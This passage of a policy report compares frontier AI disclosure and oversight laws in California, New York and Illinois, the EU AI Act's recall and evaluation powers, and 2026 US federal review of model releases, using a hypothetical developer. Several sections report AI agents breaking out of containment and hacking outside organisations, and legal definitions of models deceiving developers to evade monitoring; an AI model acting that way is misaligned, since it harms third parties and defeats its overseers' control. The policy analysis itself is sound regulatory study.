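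The EPA finished the main set of standards in 2004, about four years late. But the deadlines meant the agency had to keep working through industries it had ignored for two decades, even after public attention had moved on.

Leaving the next step to a later legislature can be quicker. Congress passed the 1990 amendments only 19 months after the EPA published its first national totals, whereas chromium trioxide took almost seven years to get from the candidate list to its sunset date. But Congress acted quickly because a bill was ready and a new president wanted it. When GAO criticized TSCA, there was no similar political opportunity, and Congress did not reform the law until 2016.

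A built-in trigger reduces the dependence on political luck, but lawmakers have to choose it before they have seen the evidence. If they pick the wrong measure, the stricter duty will apply to the wrong products. As a middle option, lawmakers could require an authority to publish a decision by a fixed date on whether a stricter duty is necessary. If the authority missed the deadline, the duty would take effect. For frontier AI, the dates would have to be much closer together than those in REACH. If Alder's worrying biology result started a seven-year process, the company might replace the model several times before needing permission to sell it.

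## The frontier AI disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois

Before it passed a disclosure law, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and the attorney general could have sued those who did. It was not a licensing bill, because developers would not have needed an official's permission to release a model.

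Eight California members of Congress opposed the bill, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, later quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he accepted the need for "proactive guardrails" but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then commissioned the expert report that recommended more transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the committee described the bill as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch".

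| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A model with an unreasonable risk of mass harm | The developer may not release it | The developer may release it, but must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Emergency shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | No requirement, though large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
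| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first serious violation | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the computation threshold | A state agency could do it by regulation | The legislature must pass a new law |

For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, the maximum penalty would have been about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

Not all of this was a response to the veto. SB 53 itself lost provisions on safety and liability after lobbying by the technology industry, Winshell reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). Late amendments also reduced the number of employees it protects as whistleblowers, according to Winshell’s *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

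### What the three laws require

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed California's *SB 53* (2025). The three laws use almost the same definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

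The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

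| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
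| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing that large developers need in order to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

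The main document large developers must publish is a frontier AI framework. It describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

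Alder, the hypothetical company with the worrying biology result, would also have to publish a transparency report on its new model. If Alder's revenue was $600 million, the report would have to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. But the laws let a developer publish this "before, or concurrently with" the release. Alder could post the biology result and release the model at the same moment on 1 June, so officials would have no time to read the report first.

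If Alder's revenue were $400 million, it would not have to publish the biology result. Its report would need only basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. The model would be just as dangerous, but the laws aim to spare smaller companies the burden.

The laws also don't require developers to run any particular test. A large developer has to explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities, but it chooses the method and decides which results count as cause for concern. The original Toxic Substances Control Act had a similar weakness.

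Unlike a typical disclosure rule, these laws require the company to follow the framework it publishes. If Alder promises in its framework to run a biology test before every release and then skips one, the attorney general can seek a penalty. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also change the framework later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The laws do answer one question that a licensing authority would face. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, such as in an encyclopedia. The other source cannot be another foundation model, such as the one behind a competitor's chatbot.

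The penalties are small for the companies involved. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer, and the main penalty clauses don't apply to smaller developers. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

### How California's law affected the next two

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. This made it more like SB 1047 than SB 53.

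Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill that December on the condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban on risky releases and replaced most of the text with California's. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". The bill also lost an audit requirement during months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

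This supports the critics of starting with disclosure. Governor Hochul wanted a milder bill, and California's SB 53 gave her a text that another large state had already adopted. She might have weakened the bill anyway, but without SB 53 she would have had to negotiate a replacement from scratch.

New York set a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. It also created an office to run the law, which California had not done, and placed it in a department that already licenses and examines banks. Large developers must pay for the office in shares that the department sets.

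Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The NYU center reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology industry's lobbying against it.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with any permitted redactions.

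The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including whether it follows its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough or whether a model is safe. If Alder's framework required only a weak test of its biology filter, Alder could pass the audit by running that test.

Dunne (2026) says the three laws look intentionally coordinated, with California requiring transparency, New York creating an oversight office and Illinois requiring audits. On this reading, the United States moved from disclosure to outside verification in less than ten months, though no single state had taken all the steps. California's law served as a template that weakened New York's bill but gave Illinois something to build on. Whether a mild law weakens the next one may depend on what the next legislature would have passed without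 it.

### Clauses that could lead to stricter rules

In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The legislature was anticipating a law that covers more companies rather than one that requires approval.

The law also requires three yearly reports, all first due by or from 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must summarise reports from whistleblowers. Both summaries leave out names and combine the cases. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

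That advice could eventually produce a better threshold. The department must consider new evidence, international standards, and whether outsiders can check that a model is covered. But it is not assigned to review the duties themselves or the definition of a critical safety incident, and the law does not require any official to say so if that definition turns out to be too narrow.

New York and Illinois wrote broader versions. Officials must report each year on incidents and anything else they consider relevant to frontier model safety, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The reports must include any changes to the law that the officials recommend, so an official in either state could use one to propose licensing.

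New York's office can also make rules. It may consider requiring more information from developers, such as what they learned after an incident, without waiting for the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much smaller power, which lets it accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own. New York's office can only make rules that carry out the disclosure law or add to what developers disclose, so it can't use this power to stop a release.

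New York and Illinois each have a registration requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only matters such as ownership, addresses and contact people, and officials have no stated power to reject a company because its model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so a company that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

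Whistleblower protection could matter more than these filings because it may bring officials evidence that companies prefer to withhold. In California, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

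The covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a definition Illinois copied. In California, an engineer who works on something else and notices a danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

None of the three laws sets a condition that would trigger licensing or requires an authority to consider it. Only the Illinois law automatically adds a substantially stricter duty, requiring audits from 2028 regardless of what the first reports contain. Otherwise, officials can recommend changes, but legislatures don't have to act on them. The 1990 air pollution law was much tougher on this point because it applied strict limits to large plants if the EPA was late in setting its standards.

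Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California law for lacking verification and a way to update its requirements. The group wants agencies to be able to turn good industry practices into minimum standards. That power would let disclosure lead to stronger rules without a new vote each time.

### What the laws had produced by December 2026

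Only California's law was in force by then, so the record covers less than a year.

The most visible results of these laws are the frameworks that developers have published. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. It said it had supported the law because developers should be transparent about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

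Developers were writing such frameworks before any law required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, dates the first one to September 2023 and lists twelve developers with published policies. SB 53 acknowledges that this was already industry practice among the major developers. The law made the frameworks binding and perhaps somewhat more detailed.

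The Future of Life Institute also judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. The institute was assessing company policies, not making an official finding on whether anyone had broken the law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the statute itself against ten principles, including safety and accountability. It found only partial or vague alignment and concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent".

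Much less is known about incidents. Developers' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state does not appear to have published a count. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's official record of the yearly summaries, listed none as filed because the first was not due until January 2027.

The reporting duty in California's SB 53 covers little, as its best-known test showed. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

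Such an event can fall outside the statute. Losing control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The same condition applies when someone steals a model's weights, even though a thief could keep using the model for years. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.

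SB 1047 had a wider definition. It covered models acting without a user's request and the theft of model weights, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that narrowing the law had been a mistake. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definition, so their 72-hour deadlines will apply to an equally small set of events.

Requiring reports only after serious harm is a major defect in a law meant to gather evidence. Near misses are the most useful incidents for a regulator because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. They are also far more common than disasters, so they provide more evidence. A law that leaves them out will produce few reports, and legislators may mistake the small number for a sign of safety.

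California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 by early December 2026, and the state does not appear to have published how many people work on the law or how much they spend. SB 53 contained no appropriation. It included a plan for a framework for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that might have given state researchers the means to study AI models, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

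One small sign of growing state capacity is that a contributor to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services. But another contributor has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Officials also do not appear to have used any disclosure to set a threshold. All three states chose 10^26 operations, a figure that *Frontier AI Regulation* had mentioned in 2023, before any of these laws existed. The companies set the more important thresholds when they decide in their frameworks which capabilities are dangerous. Officials could compare those choices and look for a common standard, which would be very useful in writing a future licensing law. This would be easier if the laws required developers to measure the same things in the same way. Illinois has taken a small step in that direction by requiring risk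 summaries in a machine-readable format.

### A ceiling or a beginning

In *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, an essay from Georgetown University, Nebhnani asks whether California's disclosure rules will lead to stronger oversight or "harden into a regulatory ceiling". Nebhnani finds the same retreat in the state's rules for companion chatbots. One bill would have kept these chatbots away from children unless companies proved them safe, but California instead adopted a law that mainly requires warnings and safety protocols.

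Nebhnani worries most that the offices receiving the reports lack technical experts. David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told Nebhnani that how well SB 53 works would depend on whether the Office of Emergency Services, the Department of Justice and the Department of Technology could evaluate what developers send them.

Nebhnani writes that for disclosure to become a first step, officials should check companies' risk assessments against independent benchmarks, order more tests or safeguards where necessary, and pursue serious failures. Better staff could check the assessments, but SB 53 gives no office the power to order tests or safeguards, so that would need another law. If the state hired experts, it could understand a dangerous result but could respond only if the company had broken a disclosure rule or its own framework.

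John Bailey's October 2026 comparison of the three laws for AEI is more favourable. Bailey supports mandated transparency as a starting point, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. This is probably the laws' strongest feature so far, and it is useful whether or not licensing follows. A company under commercial pressure can quietly abandon a voluntary policy, but in California it now has to publish the change and explain it.

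*Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says more should follow. The Carnegie report recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. It also lists basic choices the state still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

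California has kept legislating. In 2026 it adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits and assessments, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Newsom's November proposal for shutdown powers and mandatory outside oversight would restore parts of the bill he vetoed. Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

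These moves are evidence that a disclosure law doesn't end political interest in stricter rules. But Newsom and Bonta made their proposals before the state's first incident summary was due, and SB 53 played no part in making public the hack that embarrassed its supporters. Demand for a stronger law may have come more from SB 53's narrowness than from anything developers reported under it.

Congress could also override these laws. A bipartisan draft bill of 2026 would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that it would affect laws like these three most. If such a ban took effect before 2028, Illinois might never receive its first audit.

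## The EU AI Act: documentation duties with power to withdraw a model

The European Commission can have an AI model taken off the market, a power California's officials lack even when a model's safety report is alarming. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lets a company release a general-purpose model without anyone's approval. The company has to document the model and, if the model is among the most capable, test it for dangers and reduce them. If the company falls short, the Commission can fine it or have the model withdrawn.

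### What developers must do

Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation about how it built and tested the model and show it to the Commission on request. It must also explain the model to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk".

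Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, such as serious harm to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. The Act has no revenue test, so it would cover the hypothetical company Alder even if its sales were small. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so notice can be due before training is complete.

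The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves, unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. To change California's threshold, the legislature would have to pass a new law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless. These options partly address the complaint that computation is a poor proxy for danger.

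Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The duty to reduce risks goes beyond disclosure. Under the AI Act, unlike under the state laws, Alder could break the law by releasing its model with a filter that didn't work, although no official would have to check the filter first.

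### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can sign the code or comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused.

Signatories write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For each systemic-risk model, they send a report on its risks, tests and safeguards, normally by the model's release. Each signatory sets the acceptable level of risk in its framework, as companies do under the state laws, but the AI Office can challenge that choice.

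The code also requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face hack fell below California's reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU of it under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. However, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on the RubyGems incident, writes Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

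### From a request to a recall

The AI Office has several powers, which it can use roughly in order of severity:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | When it needs documents or answers to check compliance | Several requests since August 2026 |
| Evaluate a model | When the information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
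| Ask for safeguards | When an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When it considers this necessary and appropriate | None |
| Fine the developer | When the developer breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, or fails to comply with one of the steps above | None |

Suppose an official reads Alder's biology result and asks how the company tested its filter. If the answer is inadequate, the AI Office can test the filter itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets officials demand the model's source code and weights, and as much access as Alder's own employees have. They can also make Alder turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

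Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to fix a failed safeguard, such as a filter, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer binding commitments instead. Although these measures are formally requests, a developer that refuses one can be fined.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder had a turnover of €600 million, it could be fined up to €18 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

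Even before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures that keep a model off the market. To do so, it needs evidence that the developer has apparently broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

With this power, the Commission could stop Alder from releasing its model on 1 June, but only if it acted in time. The Act has no waiting period, and Alder could send its report on the day of release. If the AI Office did nothing, the model would go on sale. The Commission would also have to show a probable violation, whereas under a licence Alder would have to show that its filter worked.

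### When the powers began and how the Commission has used them

The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the package postponed many of the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models. They also put the AI Office in charge of supervising many AI systems that companies build on their own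 models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

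A more serious test came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations in the summer. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission asked about every breach of containment by a model, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

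These questions would be useful to anyone designing a licensing law, because they cover near misses that companies had no reason to publicise. They also show an advantage of investigative powers over a fixed list of disclosures, which is that officials who find a gap in what a company has told them can ask for more without waiting for a new law.

### Staff and confidential evidence

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36 for the evaluation unit, which may be a different count of the same people.

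This is far more expertise than any of the three American states is known to have, but it is not much for supervising every major developer. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can warn the office about systemic risks, and its members helped write the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic.

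Until August 2026, officials depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, which had raised concern about hacking. In September, Euronews published *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The AI Office can now set a deadline for access and fine a company that misses it.

Much of what the AI Office receives stays confidential. It can see a model's technical documentation, the full safety reports, incident reports and answers to its questions. It also has a channel for whistleblowers. The public gets the summary of training data and whatever companies publish about safety. The code of practice allows companies to publish a shortened version of their safety reports.

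Confidentiality lets officials see weaknesses that would be dangerous to publish, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the office has missed a warning. If the Commission later used these files to propose a licensing law, members of the European Parliament would have to accept much of the evidence without being able to check it.

### Models still in testing

The Act's powers over the market may not cover some of the dangers that have worried people most. The agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers say this exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach.

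The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model before its release. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market.

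Even if the Commission is right about the duties, a recall would do little about a model its developer hasn't released. A fine could still hurt a developer with other products on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised a related problem with Soares. A company can say it has fixed a fault or switched to a different model, leaving nothing to withdraw. He suggested that regulators could instead require specific precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company resolves a safety problem.

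### Whether a recall power leads to licensing

Some evidence already supports the worry that a recall power will seem sufficient. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. When journalists asked about his call, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another Commission statement that month stressed that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that in October Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

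The Commission was thus arguing that it didn't need new powers because it already had one, which it had never used. But officials would be expected to defend a law they had only just begun to enforce, and they weren't blocking a licensing bill. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, also said she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to pace the technology. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but requires more resources and political backing.

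The argument that these powers will prepare the EU for licensing is strongest for the power to evaluate models. To evaluate Alder's model, officials would have to choose the tests, run them and decide what counted as a failure. A licensing authority would need all of those skills. But the AI Office doesn't have to evaluate any particular model, and so far it appears only to have asked questions. American drug reviewers, by contrast, gained their experience after 1938 because they had to judge the evidence in each application before a deadline.

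A recall power on its own probably builds less skill, because officials will rarely use it. It also becomes harder to use as a model spreads, because withdrawing an established model, unlike refusing a new one, disrupts the businesses that rely on it. The developer could challenge the decision in court, and a defeat might make the Commission as cautious as the EPA became after losing the asbestos case. A successful recall, though, would set a useful precedent for judging what evidence justifies keeping a model off the market.

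The EU could take a smaller step towards licensing by adding a waiting period. Developers that sign the code already send the AI Office a safety report by the time of release, and the Commission already has an emergency power to keep a model off the market. If the law required the report 30 days earlier, the AI Office would have time to object before release, much as the FDA did under the 1938 drug law. The office would need enough staff to read every report in that time. The waiting period would also not prevent a model from escaping during testing.

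## US federal control of model releases in 2026

By August 2026, when the European Commission could start enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, the US government had made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch. Congress had passed no licensing or disclosure law for frontier AI. Officials gained this influence in about three months, through export rules, private requests and the companies' fear of what might happen if they refused.

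### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking computer systems. Anthropic chose which organisations could use the model, through an initiative called Project Glasswing. The announcement began the process that led to a presidential order in June, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

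Some people in the administration wanted firm control. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) recounts. President Trump was more hesitant, and in May he pulled a draft order hours before the signing ceremony because he worried it would slow American companies in their race with China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause ruling out licensing. Politico called the shorter period the AI industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

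The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text of the order, Executive Order 14409. It told officials to set up a process with these steps:

1. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
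2. A developer can ask whether its model is one of them.
3. If it is, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

The developer could decline to take part. The order also stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and relied on existing budgets.

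The order would not have covered Alder's biology result, because the NSA's test covers only hacking. If Alder's model had also been good at hacking and Alder had planned to give it to partners on 1 June, the company could have given officials access on 2 May. The order gave officials no way to stop Alder if they found something alarming, so on paper it was weaker than merger control.

### The export controls and GPT-5.6

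Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic had to withdraw public access to both. Export controls are a licensing system, but Congress designed them for trade in sensitive goods and technology, and no administration had used them against an AI model in this way before.

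The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Anthropic's customers learned without warning that the government could shut off a supplier they depended on, and nobody had published what Anthropic had to do to get its models back.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said it was starting with "a limited preview" at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

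Officials also took over decisions about early access. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners, under a programme called Gold Eagle. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and notes that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

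The order gave officials until the start of August to write the voluntary framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they finished it and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, but that the White House refused to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to release it, but it was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

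### Whether this was licensing

Conner argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. Officials were setting the standards for new models and deciding who could use them early and when the public could have them. When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, who had proposed disclosure measures with Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, Ball wrote that events had proved him right.

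The administration said that companies took part by choice and that its order ruled out licensing. This accurately described the order. De Mooy, a critic of the process, agrees that an executive order can't force companies to hand over their models unless it relies on a power Congress has already granted.

What happens when officials do nothing is a better test of whether the arrangement worked like a licence. Under the order, a developer could release its model without their approval. But once officials had asked OpenAI to wait, it held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6 until they cleared it, so their inaction would have kept the model from most customers, as it would under a licence. OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models, and few companies would take that risk with their main product.

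Conner and Ball are therefore right about the effect on these releases, but two interventions in one month don't make a settled system. Without a statute, a developer has no legal deadline to hold officials to, and a new president could end the reviews or make them harsher without asking Congress. The arrangement also depends on developers cooperating. *Just Security*'s essay, written days after the order, warned that a voluntary process cannot bind a reckless company or one under a foreign adversary's control. Export controls gave officials some power over American companies, but they would do little about a model that a foreign developer had already put online.

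### Requirements that nobody knew

Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a model approved. The administration did not seem to know what safety measures would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

The NSA's test would not have answered that, because it was meant to identify which models deserved a review. Hacking is a good area for such a test. *Just Security* points out that testers can check whether a software flaw exists and whether a model exploits it, whereas experts disagree about how to measure a model's help with a biological weapon. But a high score shows only that a model is good at hacking. Officials still have to decide whether a filter that blocks 99% of malicious requests is good enough, or whether the developer must also check its customers' identities. They also have to weigh the harm from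 attackers against the benefit to people who would use the same model to find and fix flaws.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and suggests what a fair process would make public:

| Question | What De Mooy wants the government to publish | What the public knew by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models face review? | The kinds of capability that count and the standard of evidence | Officials look at advanced hacking ability, using a secret test |
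| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, after which the release goes ahead unless officials invoke a specific legal power | Up to 30 days, with no known rule on when the period starts or what follows it |
| Who gets early access? | The criteria for choosing organisations | No criteria |
| What if a developer disagrees? | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | No appeal procedure |
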